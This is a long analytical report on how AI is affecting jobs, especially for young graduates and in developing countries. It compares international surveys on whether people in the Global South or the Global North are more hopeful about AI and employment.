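Employers elsewhere have also become more reluctant to hire beginners. In *Generative AI*, an article that France's central bank published in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of Britain in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts.

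### Why other studies find little or no effect

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment when the class of 2026 left university, as would be expected if AI were shutting graduates out of work. The data came from the monthly household survey that the US government uses to measure unemployment. Fairlie and Wu compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with graduates in the four previous summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one as unemployed raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points but didn't change the result.

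The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now serves coffee is missing from Brynjolfsson's exposed occupations but counts as employed for Fairlie and Wu. Employment in good entry-level jobs can therefore fall while unemployment stays steady. The choice of comparison years also matters. If AI had been gradually reducing hiring since 2023, some of the earlier summers would already include part of its effect, and 2026 would look less unusual.

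The samples also differ. ADP's customers are larger than the average firm, and Brynjolfsson's sample over-represents exposed occupations. Household surveys cover the whole country but include few young people in any one occupation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison with a large government survey for 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources gave similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differed most for education, health and public administration. The payroll figures thus seem about right for office industries but too high for the economy as a whole.

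A harder problem is that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, as the Harvard economist David Deming pointed out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). He suspects remote work caused the decline. Frank, Sabet, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, also found that the deterioration started too early for AI to be the original cause.

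Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations had been losing ground. These occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and by November 2022 they had returned to about their earlier position relative to others. For young workers they then fell about 17 points further, which the end of a boom cannot easily explain. Allowing for remote work reduced the estimated gap only from 18 points to about 15, while allowing for education halved it to 9. The data can't show whether graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or because AI is replacing the knowledge that a degree provides.

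The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment rose over three years both for young graduates and for young workers without a degree, who are much less likely to be in occupations exposed to AI. The institute's researchers conclude that AI is probably not driving the weak job market for young people. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes in its review of the dispute that a general slowdown can hit beginners hardest because they are the ones looking for work. AI may still have worsened the job market in some occupations.

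The fall in hiring for junior office jobs looks real, and AI probably explains some of it. The 19 percent shortfall is too high an estimate of AI's effect on young Americans generally. No study has yet counted the good jobs AI created in the same period.

### One worker in four in Southeast Asia

There is less evidence of actual job losses in developing countries. The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) covers the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which includes Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam and wealthy Singapore. It estimates that 22.9 percent of the region's workers, nearly 80 million people, are in occupations that generative AI could reshape. Only 3.3 percent, or 11.7 million, are in the most exposed category, which includes typists, data-entry clerks and payroll clerks. Women are about twice as likely as men to hold such jobs.

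Reshaping a job means changing some of its tasks. AI could draft an accountant's report, but someone still has to ask the client about a missing invoice. As with the World Bank's figures, workers can be in exposed occupations even if their employers don't use AI. Even in Singapore, where 42.2 percent of workers are in exposed occupations, 71.5 percent of firms in an early 2026 survey hadn't begun to adopt AI. Across the region, the number of people in exposed occupations rose from 74 million in 2022 to 80 million in 2025.

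The good news is weaker for young people. Between 2022 and 2024, their employment in highly exposed clerical jobs fell sharply in the Philippines and Thailand, while employment in highly exposed occupations kept growing in Vietnam. Youth unemployment did not rise in the Philippines or Thailand. The ILO does not attribute the fall in clerical employment to AI and suggests that changes in hiring or in young people's choice of education may explain it. The fall still resembles the American pattern, and steady unemployment doesn't show that the young people found equally good work.

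Jobs exposed to AI are also often the better ones. In Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam, employees in the second-most-exposed category, which includes accountants and software developers, earned notably more than those with little or no exposure. A country could therefore lose a large part of its professional class even if AI eliminated few jobs overall.

### Outsourced work

An American company contracts out its call centre work to Manila because agents there cost less than Americans. If software can answer the calls for less than either, the wage difference stops mattering. The company can also end the contract without dismissing any of its own staff, so a job that moved to the Philippines may disappear before a similar job in Ohio.

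About two in five jobs in the Philippine capital region, where outsourcing firms cluster, are exposed to generative AI, according to BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026). AI can reduce the number of call-center agents without doing their whole job. If each agent handles 14 percent more calls, as in the experiment Sachs described, 88 agents can do the work of 100. Lower prices might bring in enough new business to keep all 100, and the ILO has found no large-scale job losses so far. But the customers are abroad, so the Philippine government can do little to make them buy more.

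In the longer term, AI could threaten careers that poorer countries have only begun to offer. In *AI and the Global South*, a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, Danish (2026) calls this risk "premature de-professionalization", a term from a World Bank working paper. As countries grow richer, a rising share of their people usually work in skilled services such as finance and engineering. With AI, that share might stop rising at a lower level, while the country is still poor. Danish also quotes a 2025 report in which the World Bank warned that AI could limit the creation of quality jobs in skilled services, particularly in developing countries. That risk remains, although the Bank was more hopeful in its 2026 report.

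### Factories that return to rich countries

Automation could close the route from cheap labour to industrial wealth that Sachs described. Suppose, as an invented example, that a shirt takes an hour to sew, workers earn $1 an hour in Bangladesh and $20 in Spain, and shipping a shirt to Spain costs $1. Ignoring other costs, the Bangladeshi shirt costs $2 and the Spanish one $20. Now suppose a robot cuts the work to three minutes. Labour then costs 5 cents per shirt in Bangladesh and $1 in Spain. The 95 cents saved on wages no longer covers shipping, so the Spanish shirt is slightly cheaper even if both factories pay the same price for the robot.

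Spain would gain few jobs, since one worker with a robot makes as many shirts as 20 did without one. Most of those 20 jobs would disappear. No employment survey could record the factory jobs that poor countries elsewhere would then never get.

This danger is the most speculative, because clothing makers in Asia still rarely use such machines. The ILO's estimate for Southeast Asia leaves out industrial robots, so it doesn't show how many factory workers are at risk.

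### Profits that go abroad

Companies have invested more than $1.5 trillion in AI worldwide, most of it in a handful of large economies. Danish is worried that developing countries will supply data and cheap labour while the returns go elsewhere. That could eliminate jobs beyond the ones AI replaces.

Suppose an insurer in Nairobi replaces ten clerks, who each earn $5,000 a year, with a foreign AI service that costs $20,000 a year. The clerks spent most of their combined $50,000 in local shops. The insurer now saves $30,000 a year. If it cuts its premiums or opens a branch, some of that money supports other jobs in Kenya. If it pays the money to shareholders overseas, the shops lose customers and may dismiss staff too. The supplier could also raise its price once the clerks have gone. The World Bank warns against deeper dependence on a single supplier.

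Countries have imported computers and phones for decades and gained jobs from using them, so buying foreign technology isn't harmful in itself. The effect depends on what local firms do with their savings and on whether they can switch suppliers. Danish offers no estimate of how many jobs are at risk.

The paper gives examples of the jobs that AI brings. A few researchers get recruitment bonuses of $100 million, while many thousands of people, mostly in the Global South, label images and text to train models. Many of these labellers are freelancers with low wages and no job security, and some have to look at graphic pictures and videos. Data centres employ builders and electricians temporarily but need few permanent staff. A count of the jobs AI creates would include all of these, but few people would call this kind of data labelling a quality job.

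### Why earlier technologies created more work

The main reply to the doubters is that people have feared machines before and ended up with more work and higher pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, despite their findings on young workers, point out that employment and real wages grew strongly after computers spread. Old tasks disappeared, but new products and services needed people to do the many things machines could not.

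For the outcome to differ this time, AI would have to do much of the new work too. Suppose technology eliminates 3 percent of jobs each year and new kinds of work add 4 percent, so employment grows by 1 percent. If AI can do half of the new work from the start, new jobs for people add only 2 percent, and employment shrinks by 1 percent a year. A loom could not do the jobs that cheap cloth created, but a general AI system might be able to do the jobs it creates. In 2025, AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on one test of economically valuable tasks. But the test covered existing tasks, and nobody knows how much of the work of the 2030s will still need people.

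AI could also break the pattern by being too weak. The economist Daron Acemoglu uses the term "so-so automation" for technology that replaces workers without raising productivity much. One example would be a chatbot that is slightly cheaper than a human agent but no better. Prices hardly fall, so customers have little extra to spend, and there is no boom to create new jobs.

Rapid change is also harder on workers. If change takes forty years, older workers can retire from a shrinking occupation while younger ones train for something else. If it takes five, a 45-year-old translator may have to start again in an entry-level job. Even the computer age, which the optimists cite, was hard on people without degrees. Between 2004 and 2024, the real earnings of American high-school graduates rose by only about 3 percent in total, according to Sachs.

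Even if AI follows the historical pattern and creates more jobs than it destroys worldwide, the new jobs may not be in the developing countries that lost the old ones. A call-centre agent laid off in Manila can't easily take a new job in California.

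## Whether other surveys find the same divide

Other pollsters have also found that people in rich countries are more pessimistic about AI and jobs than people in developing countries. But none of the surveys below found that most people in developing countries expect AI to add jobs on balance. The gap is wide when pollsters ask about new jobs, almost disappears when they ask about job losses, and reverses when they ask people whether they worry about their own jobs.

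### Pew's question about fewer or more jobs

Pew's 37-country survey, published on 17 September 2026, is the best independent check on the FII Institute's result. Pew asked whether AI would lead to fewer or more jobs in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. People could also answer that it would not make much difference or that they weren't sure.

Pew ranks the 37 countries by the share of people giving each answer and reports the share in the middle country. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) gives these medians as 46 percent for fewer jobs, 9 percent for more, 13 percent for not much difference and 25 percent for not sure. They add up to only 93 percent because the middle country can be different for each answer.

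*More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect fewer jobs. The share was highest in South Korea and Australia, at 76 percent each, followed by the United States at 71 percent. People who expected fewer jobs outnumbered those who expected more in 34 of the 37 countries. The three exceptions were all developing countries. In Nigeria, 27 percent expected more jobs and 26 percent fewer, while in Thailand and the Philippines "not sure" was the more common answer.

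Pew therefore found the same divide as the FII Institute, but much less hope. The Nigerian figures show how both results can be true. About 47 percent of Nigerians expected neither more jobs nor fewer, or had no opinion. Among the rest, 51 percent expected more jobs, which is not far below the FII Institute's figure of at most 57 percent for the South. The FII Institute's figure could also include many undecided people.

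Pew's samples are also less likely to miss people who have little interest in technology. In the United States, Pew questioned 3,488 members of its American Trends Panel between 22 and 28 June 2026. Members answer online, but Pew selects them at random and doesn't let people sign up themselves. Elsewhere, Pew usually interviews random samples by telephone or in person, so it can reach people who aren't online.

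Pew groups countries differently from the FII Institute, using the World Bank's categories, which are based on national income per person. All 37 countries in Pew's survey are high-income or middle-income, so the poorest countries are missing from this survey as well.

In many of the middle-income countries Pew surveyed, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect fewer jobs. Much of the difference arose because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure. In most Southern countries, the FII survey's respondents were more urban, more educated or better off than the population. Pew's results suggest that such people are more likely to have an opinion, and that it is often pessimistic. Over-representing them is therefore unlikely, on its own, to explain the South's optimism, although people who join online panels may differ from other educated people in their enthusiasm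 for technology.

The United States is the only country where Pew had asked the question before. The share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose by 7 percentage points in two years, which is consistent with the FII Institute's finding that doubt grew in the Global North.

### Surveys of hope, excitement and worry

Gallup, another American polling company, published results from 37 countries five days after Pew. Across those countries, optimism about AI outweighed concern. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also reported high levels of worry in Western countries. The two surveys could have led to opposite headlines, with Pew's used to report that the world fears AI and Gallup's that the world welcomes it.

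Gallup asked about feelings and Pew asked for a forecast, so the results are compatible. Someone can feel hopeful about what AI will do for medicine and still expect it to leave fewer jobs.

Gallup found that such mixed feelings were common when it tested draft survey questions about AI. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes interviews in late 2025 with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, who were asked how they understood the questions. When one draft asked whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, many refused to choose. A woman in India said she was 70 percent hopeful and 30 percent worried. A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but worried about jobs in his country and feared that AI might kill people.

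Gallup dropped the question. It now asks a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, such as whether AI makes people happy, sad or worried, so the same person can count towards both the positive and the negative total. Positive feelings would be ahead in a country where 60 percent of people were hopeful, even if 50 percent were worried.

Gallup wrote these questions for its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, and the 37 countries appear to be the first batch. For the World Poll, interviewers normally phone or visit a random sample of about 1,000 adults in each country. People who have never heard of AI skip the questions about it, so in countries with many such people, the results describe only the better-informed part of the population.

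The FII Institute's 2025 statement was about generative AI, while Pew asked about AI in general, but respondents probably had much the same technology in mind. When Gallup's interviewers asked people what AI meant to them, they mostly talked about chatbots, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as the word for any AI tool.

Pew handled mixed feelings differently, letting people say they were equally concerned and excited. A median of 41 percent did, while 37 percent were more concerned than excited. According to Lippert, concern was especially common in high-income countries.

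The Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly survey of attitudes to AI, found a similar regional pattern across 32 countries. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), published on 2 June, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to say that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and to be excited about them, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Worldwide, almost as many people were nervous as excited, and many were both. The survey also found that 62 percent of workers thought AI had saved them time in the past year. This is weak evidence of how workers expect AI to affect employment, because time saved might make a job more pleasant or allow an employer to hire fewer people.

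The AI Monitor's agreement with the FII survey is weaker evidence than Pew's, since Ipsos also carried out the FII Institute's fourth edition and very probably the fifth. Any quirk of Ipsos's online respondents that makes the South look too hopeful would affect both surveys. The pattern has at least been stable. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* reports that optimism was already much higher in the Global South than in high-income countries in 2023, when Ipsos questioned 22,816 adults in 31 countries. Worldwide, however, more people expected AI to worsen the job market than to improve it.

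A similar divide predates today's AI. In the Wellcome Global Monitor, an earlier survey of attitudes to science, Gallup found that people in high-income countries were less likely than people elsewhere to think science and technology would be good for jobs where they lived. The least educated people in those countries expected more harm than good.

### Expecting many losses and many new jobs

Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025) is the best evidence against a simple split between a hopeful South and a fearful North. It covers 23,642 adults under 75 in 30 countries, who answered online between 27 October and 4 November 2025. They rated how likely it was that AI "will lead to many new jobs being lost in my country" and how likely it was that it would lead to "many new jobs being created". The word "new" is awkward in the first statement, because the jobs people lose are usually existing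 ones. Most respondents presumably took it to mean ordinary job losses, but some may have thought of vacancies that employers would no longer open.

On average across the 30 countries, 67 percent thought many job losses were likely and 43 percent thought many new jobs were likely. The share expecting many losses was highest, at 76 percent, in both Indonesia, a developing country, and Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world. It was lowest in Japan, another rich country, at 46 percent in the report's summary and 48 percent in its full results.

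Japan's low level of concern partly reflects indecision. About 22 percent of Japanese respondents called job losses neither likely nor unlikely, compared with 9 percent in Hungary. Among Japanese respondents who chose one or the other, 62 percent expected many losses. On that measure, Japan would still rank last, but only about 3 points below Hungary.

The 30 countries can be split into two groups, roughly as the FII Institute would divide them. Twelve are developing countries: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye. The richer group of 18 consists of European countries, Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. With each country counted equally, 68 percent of people in the developing group expected many job losses, compared with 66 percent in the richer group. Many new jobs were expected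 by 54 percent in the developing group and 35 percent in the richer group, a gap of 18 points.

People in the developing and the rich countries therefore expected similar job losses, but those in the developing countries also expected new jobs to replace the lost ones.

Many respondents must have expected both heavy job losses and many new jobs. In Indonesia, 76 percent expected many losses and 68 percent expected many new jobs, so at least 44 percent expected both. These views are consistent, since an economy can close call centres and open repair shops for delivery robots in the same year. A person can also expect many losses and many new jobs without knowing which will be greater.

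Subtracting expected losses from expected new jobs gives a rough measure of the balance. The table shows the percentages for eight countries.

| | Many jobs lost | Many jobs created | Created minus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 63 | 74 | +11 |
| Indonesia | 76 | 68 | −8 |
| Japan | 48 | 38 | −10 |
| Singapore | 76 | 60 | −16 |
| United States | 69 | 40 | −29 |
| Colombia | 73 | 42 | −31 |
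| Hungary | 59 | 23 | −36 |
| France | 73 | 30 | −43 |
| Average of 30 countries | 67 | 43 | −24 |

Indonesia had the joint highest fear of job losses but the fourth most favourable balance, behind Thailand, Malaysia and India. Hungarians were among the least afraid of losses and the most pessimistic about new jobs. The eight worst balances were all in Europe and Canada. Thailand was the only country where more people expected many new jobs than many losses, and it was also one of Pew's three exceptions.

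By this measure, the divide between South and North reappears. The average balance was negative in both groups, at −14 in the developing countries and −31 in the richer ones, a gap of about 16 points. A country's income is only a rough guide to its outlook, since Colombia's balance was worse than that of the United States and Japan's was better than Brazil's.

The balance also reduces the effect of acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says, which is more common in some countries than in others. If a tenth of Indonesians call everything likely, they raise both of the country's figures by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. The FII Institute used a single statement on quality jobs, so its results can't be corrected this way. Pew avoided the problem by asking people to choose between fewer and more jobs instead of agreeing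 or disagreeing with a statement, and it still found a gap between richer and poorer countries.

A year earlier, Ipsos had also put the statement about losses to people in the same 30 countries. The share who expected many losses rose in 21 of them, including by 9 points in Britain, Poland and Singapore, but fell by 9 points in Indonesia and 7 in Brazil. On average, it rose by about 5 points in the 18 richer countries and fell by 1 in the developing ones. The FII Institute's results for the following year look similar, with doubt up by 5 points in the North and 1 in the South. Ipsos ran both surveys, and they cover different periods, but together they suggest that the North really is becoming more pessimistic.

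### Worry about one's own job

One person Gallup interviewed in Britain wasn't very worried for themselves but did worry about jobs for people early in their careers. A survey about people's own jobs can therefore have very different results from one about the whole economy.

Gallup International, which is separate from Gallup, asked people in 61 countries whether they worried that AI could replace their own jobs. It interviewed 60,458 adults between October 2025 and January 2026, online in 37 countries, by telephone in 11 and face to face in 13. It used random sampling in 26 countries and mostly quotas in the rest. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports that 36 percent overall were worried and 46 percent were not.

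Gallup International calculates a net score by subtracting the share of people who are not worried from the share who are. The score was +7 in low-income countries, 0 in middle-income countries and −20 in high-income countries, the reverse of the divide the FII Institute found. The Philippines had the highest score, +61, followed by India at +40 and Indonesia at +36. Estonia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark had the lowest, all below −40.

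Some of the averages cover countries with very different scores. South-East Asia scored +27 overall, but Malaysia scored only +9 and Thailand +2, according to The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026). Kazakhstan, which the FII Institute counts in the South, scored −40.

The scores can also depend on few people. In Pakistan, 52 percent of respondents had no paid work and about 26 percent gave no answer. Only 13 percent were worried and 10 percent were not, so fewer than a quarter of the sample determined the country's score.

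Comparing the surveys shows how much a country's position depends on the question:

- **Australia** tied for first place in Pew's survey, with 76 percent expecting fewer jobs. On worry about people's own jobs, it scored −21.
- **The Philippines** had the highest worry about people's own jobs of any country in Gallup International's survey, but in Pew's survey many Filipinos weren't sure what AI would do to the number of jobs.
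- **Sweden** had the second-lowest share expecting many new jobs in Ipsos's survey, at 26 percent, and the second-lowest worry about people's own jobs in Gallup International's.

The Australian and Swedish results fit the FII Institute's 2025 finding that most Northerners doubted AI would bring good jobs but thought their own was safe. The surveys are harder to reconcile in the South. In the FII survey, Southerners were slightly more confident about their own jobs than Northerners were, and only 20 percent of Indonesians lacked confidence that their job would survive. Gallup International's net score of +36 in Indonesia a few months later means that at least 36 percent of Indonesians were worried.

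Different wording could explain some of the conflict. The FII Institute asked people whether they agreed that their job was safe, while Gallup International asked how worried they were. A driver who thinks he will probably keep his job may still worry about losing it if he has no savings. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which would make people look more confident in the FII survey, where agreeing meant feeling safe. Differences between the samples may matter too. The claim that Southerners feel safer in their own jobs is doubtful until a pollster asks the same people both questions.

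### Americans who expect growth without jobs

Americans look hopeful or pessimistic about AI depending on whether pollsters ask about the economy or about jobs. In October 2026, the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience launched a monthly index of American opinion on AI. They questioned more than 7,300 adults online between 1 and 26 October about six subjects, including economic growth, jobs and new data centres.

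*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an index that subtracts negative responses from positive ones on each of six subjects. The expectation that AI will speed up economic growth scored +10, the only positive score, while the expectation that it will create more jobs scored −30.4. Overall sentiment was 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is on the negative side.

Expecting growth without jobs is coherent, because employment falls if output per worker grows faster than total output. Berkowitz suggests that people think AI will help society but harm them personally. The two statements don't show that, because both are about the whole economy.

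The index covers only one country, so it can't confirm or refute a divide between South and North. It does show why a general survey of optimism is a poor substitute for one about employment, since more Americans are optimistic than pessimistic about growth, but more are pessimistic than optimistic about jobs.

### How one forecast can produce different answers

A person can count as an optimist in one survey and a pessimist in another without changing her mind. For example, a hotel cook in Jakarta might expect AI to eliminate three million jobs in Indonesia, one million of them good, and create two million new ones, all good. She would count as a pessimist in a survey about the total number of jobs, but as an optimist in a survey about the number of good jobs.

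Suppose a cook expects AI to leave a million fewer jobs in total but a million more good ones. She would tell Ipsos that many job losses and many new jobs are both likely. She would tell Pew that she expects fewer jobs, but she would agree with the FII Institute that AI will create more quality jobs than it destroys. If she thinks no machine will learn to cook as she does, she would tell Gallup International that she isn't worried about her own job. She might also tell Gallup that AI makes her both happy and worried.

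The time frame also matters. Pew asked about the next 20 years. Ipsos set no date in its statements, but they were part of a survey about 2026, so respondents may have pictured the next year or so. South Korea tied for most pessimistic in Pew's survey, but in Ipsos's survey 65 percent of South Koreans expected many job losses, slightly below the average. Perhaps many South Koreans expect AI to take jobs eventually but not soon.

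### Which part of the FII finding other surveys confirm

The other surveys support the FII Institute's claim that people in the North are more pessimistic about AI's net effect on employment. Pew's evidence is the most convincing because Pew is a different pollster and used better samples. Ipsos's predictions survey suggests that the North and South differ mainly in their expectations about new jobs.

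The evidence that the South is hopeful is much weaker. Pew and Ipsos each found optimists ahead in only one country, and neither survey gives reason to think that people in developing countries are less afraid of job losses. None of these pollsters asked about quality jobs, so the exact shares of doubters, 43 and 70 percent, come only from the FII survey.

| Survey | Countries and dates | Sample | Subject | Result |
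|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 37, published September 2026 | Random samples | Fewer or more jobs in 20 years | Expectation of fewer jobs more common in high-income countries |
| Gallup | 37, published September 2026 | Normally random, by phone or in person | Feelings about AI | Optimism ahead of concern across the 37 countries; high worry in the West |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | 32, published June 2026 | Online | Excitement and nervousness | More excitement in Asia and Latin America; more nervousness in Europe and North America |
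| Ipsos predictions | 30, October–November 2025 | 23,642 people, online | Many jobs lost; many created | Losses: 68% in developing countries, 66% in richer ones; new jobs: 54% and 35% |
| Gallup International | 61, October 2025–January 2026 | 60,458 people, online, by phone and in person | Worry about own job | More worry in low-income countries (+7) than in high-income ones (−20) |
| Axios and CivicScience | United States, October 2026 | More than 7,300 people, online | Growth and jobs | Growth +10; jobs −30.4 |

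## What could explain the difference between South and North

People in the Global South may expect more good jobs from AI because it can do less of their current work, they are more hopeful in general, they trust their governments more, or AI has served them better so far. The survey may also widen the gap, since it misses many poorer people and counts agreement as hope. General optimism probably explains part of the 27-point gap, while the difference in how much current work AI can do explains little of it. Comparing these explanations properly would require the individual survey answers, which the FII Institute has not released.

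A good explanation should also fit what other pollsters found. In Ipsos's predictions survey, people in developing and rich countries expected similar job losses but differed by 18 points on new jobs. Gallup International found more worry about people's own jobs in poor countries than in rich ones.

### Lower exposure of jobs

If people judge AI by its threat to jobs like their own, those in rich countries should be more pessimistic, because a larger share of their jobs is exposed to AI. For example, a translator in Madrid has probably seen AI do her work, while a market trader in Accra has not.

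Individuals seem to notice how exposed their jobs are to AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 80,508 users of its AI model, Claude, which also conducted the interviews and classified the answers. The study measures an occupation's exposure by the share of its tasks for which people use Claude. For every 10 percentage points of exposure, the share of people who said AI was replacing them, or soon would, rose by 1.3 percentage points. The most exposed quarter of respondents mentioned this threat three times as often as the least exposed quarter.

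But the effect is too small to explain the FII result. If the average job in the North were 30 points more exposed than in the South, worry would be only about 4 points higher. A direct question might show a larger effect, because people in open interviews mention only some of their worries, but the effect would have to be several times larger to produce a 27-point gap.

Exposure to AI should also mainly affect how many job losses people expect, and Ipsos found almost no difference between South and North on that question. Lower exposure should make people in poorer countries less worried about their own jobs, but Gallup International found the opposite. The difference in exposure is probably also smaller among FII's respondents than in the general population, because its Southern respondents were more urban and educated than their compatriots and so more likely to work in offices.

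Singapore is another exception, because many of its workers are exposed to AI but its public is generally hopeful. The Economics Observatory, a British website on which economists explain research, compared national income with answers to an Ipsos poll. In every country with an income per person below about $36,000, adjusted for local prices, people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. People in richer countries were usually more cautious, but those in Singapore, which is also rich, were strongly optimistic.

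The same article summarises a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found lower expectations of AI's economic effects in more developed countries. One explanation it offers is that people in poorer countries see AI as a way to modernise industries and make up for missing skills. This fits Ipsos's results better than exposure does, because it concerns people's hopes of gain rather than their fear of loss. The article notes that such explanations are hard to test.

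### Optimism about the country and the future

In the 2026 FII survey, 85 percent of Saudi respondents said their country was heading in the right direction, a share that only Vietnam and China exceeded, according to Al Eqtisadiah. Across Europe, three-quarters thought their country was on the wrong track, Al-Saud wrote. People who think their country is heading in the right direction will probably expect AI to improve things too, so answers about jobs may partly reflect a general mood.

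The Saudi results are consistent with this. 71 percent of Saudis expected life in their country to get better, compared with 47 percent of respondents worldwide, a difference of 24 points. The difference was only 12 points on whether AI had improved everyday life. On quality jobs, The National reported 66 percent for the Middle East and North Africa, about 20 points above the probable worldwide figure. Saudi Arabia therefore exceeds the worldwide figure on general optimism by at least as much as the region does on optimism about AI and jobs.

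Even so, mood is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Its contribution depends on how much the South and North differ in mood and on how strongly mood is correlated with views of AI. At most 25 percent of Europeans thought their country was on the right track, 60 points below the Saudi figure. If the whole South and North differed by 60 points, mood would explain the full 27-point gap only if people content with their country's direction were 45 points more likely than discontented people to expect a gain in quality jobs (60 percent of 45 is 27).

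The actual difference between South and North in the share of people content with their country's direction is almost certainly smaller, since Saudi Arabia ranked third of 32 countries. If it were 40 points, mood could explain the whole 27-point gap only if contented people were about 68 points more likely than others to be hopeful about AI and jobs, for example 80 percent against 12. Few attitudes are so closely linked. If contented people were 25 points more likely to be hopeful, which is more typical, mood would account for 10 of the 27 points. The FII Institute could check this by comparing Southern and Northern respondents who gave the same answer about their country's direction. Any remaining gap would be the part that general mood doesn't explain.

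Changes over time also suggest that mood doesn't fully explain the difference. Ipsos (2026) interviewed nearly 30,000 people in 38 markets for *Global Trends*. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who were optimistic about themselves and their families fell by 16 percentage points in both the United States and Brazil. Americans also became more pessimistic about AI and jobs, but Brazilians became less likely to expect many job losses.

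The *Global Trends* study also found that 55 percent of people were optimistic about themselves and their families, 36 percent about their country and 25 percent about the world. People who feel safe in their own job but doubt that AI will bring good jobs may simply be applying to AI a common tendency to be more optimistic about their own lives than about the wider world.

Optimism about technology is a more specific possibility. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) trained a statistical model to predict whether people thought AI was good or bad for humanity. The model used 287 other pieces of information about each of 40,960 people in 24 countries, taken from the World Values Survey, an international academic study. The best predictor was the belief that science and technology make the world better.

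People's beliefs about science overlap with their views of AI but don't determine them. Given one person with a favourable view of AI and one with an unfavourable view, the model correctly identified which was which about 77 percent of the time. Without the question about science, it was still right about 75 percent of the time, partly because other answers carried some of the same information.

Faith in science does not explain which countries are favourable to AI either. The researchers sorted the 24 countries into three groups by their people's values and circumstances, leaving out views of AI. The group with the least faith in science (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) was the most favourable, at 65.7 percent of people with an opinion. This compares with 57.3 percent in ten other developing countries and 61.0 percent in ten countries that were all rich except Thailand. With each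 country counted equally, the 14 developing countries in the first two groups average about 60 percent, almost the same as the mostly rich group. The South's greater hope in the FII survey may therefore be specific to jobs, or to the kind of people who answer online surveys.

### Trust in government and institutions

If AI eliminates jobs, a government can retrain workers, support them while they look for new jobs and tax the companies that profit. People who expect their government to do this have less reason to fear AI. In the 2026 FII survey, 83 percent of Saudis trusted government bodies in a crisis, the highest share among the 32 countries. Fewer than one in five Europeans trusted politicians to act in the public interest.

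These two figures exaggerate the contrast, because a person can trust the authorities to handle a flood and still think politicians are selfish. Some respondents in Saudi Arabia, which is not a democracy, may also hesitate to criticise the state in a survey.

A Thai study cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found that trust in AI systems used by the government depended largely on trust in the government. In a Pew survey reported by IT-Online, the share of people who trust their own government to regulate AI ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece. But someone can trust the state to regulate AI well and still expect AI to leave fewer good jobs.

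The evidence on general views of AI is mixed. Flanders and Nungsari found that people with more confidence in institutions were more favourable to AI in some groups of countries. But when their model controlled for other factors, confidence in the government could be associated with an unfavourable view. One possible reason is that people who think officials are corrupt or incompetent may welcome a machine as a fairer alternative. The researchers could not test this because the survey didn't ask about it.

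### Use of AI and experience with it

People who find AI useful may expect it to be good for the economy too. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which covers a survey of 47 countries, reports that 80 percent of people in emerging economies used AI regularly, compared with 58 percent in advanced ones. Three-quarters of people in emerging economies thought they could use it effectively, compared with half in advanced ones. PwC's *Middle East workforce embraces AI alongside prioritising job security and skills development* (2025) reports that about eight in ten employees in the Middle East said AI had made them more productive.

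Other evidence points the opposite way. Anthropic found that people in richer countries used Claude more. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 percent in India and 12 percent in Kenya.

Both sets of results can be right, because the 47-country survey used online panels. Indians on these panels may use AI more than Germans on them, even though Germans as a whole use it more. The same is probably true of the FII survey. More frequent use could therefore help explain why its Southern respondents were hopeful, but it can't explain the views of people across the South.

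Good experiences with AI also seem unlikely to make people less worried about jobs. In Anthropic's interviews, the people whose work AI had slowed down were relatively worried, and some of them were artists and writers who feared for their market. Among everyone else, those who reported the largest gains in speed worried most about being replaced. An accountant who finishes two hours' work in 15 minutes may be pleased with AI and still wonder how many accountants her firm will need.

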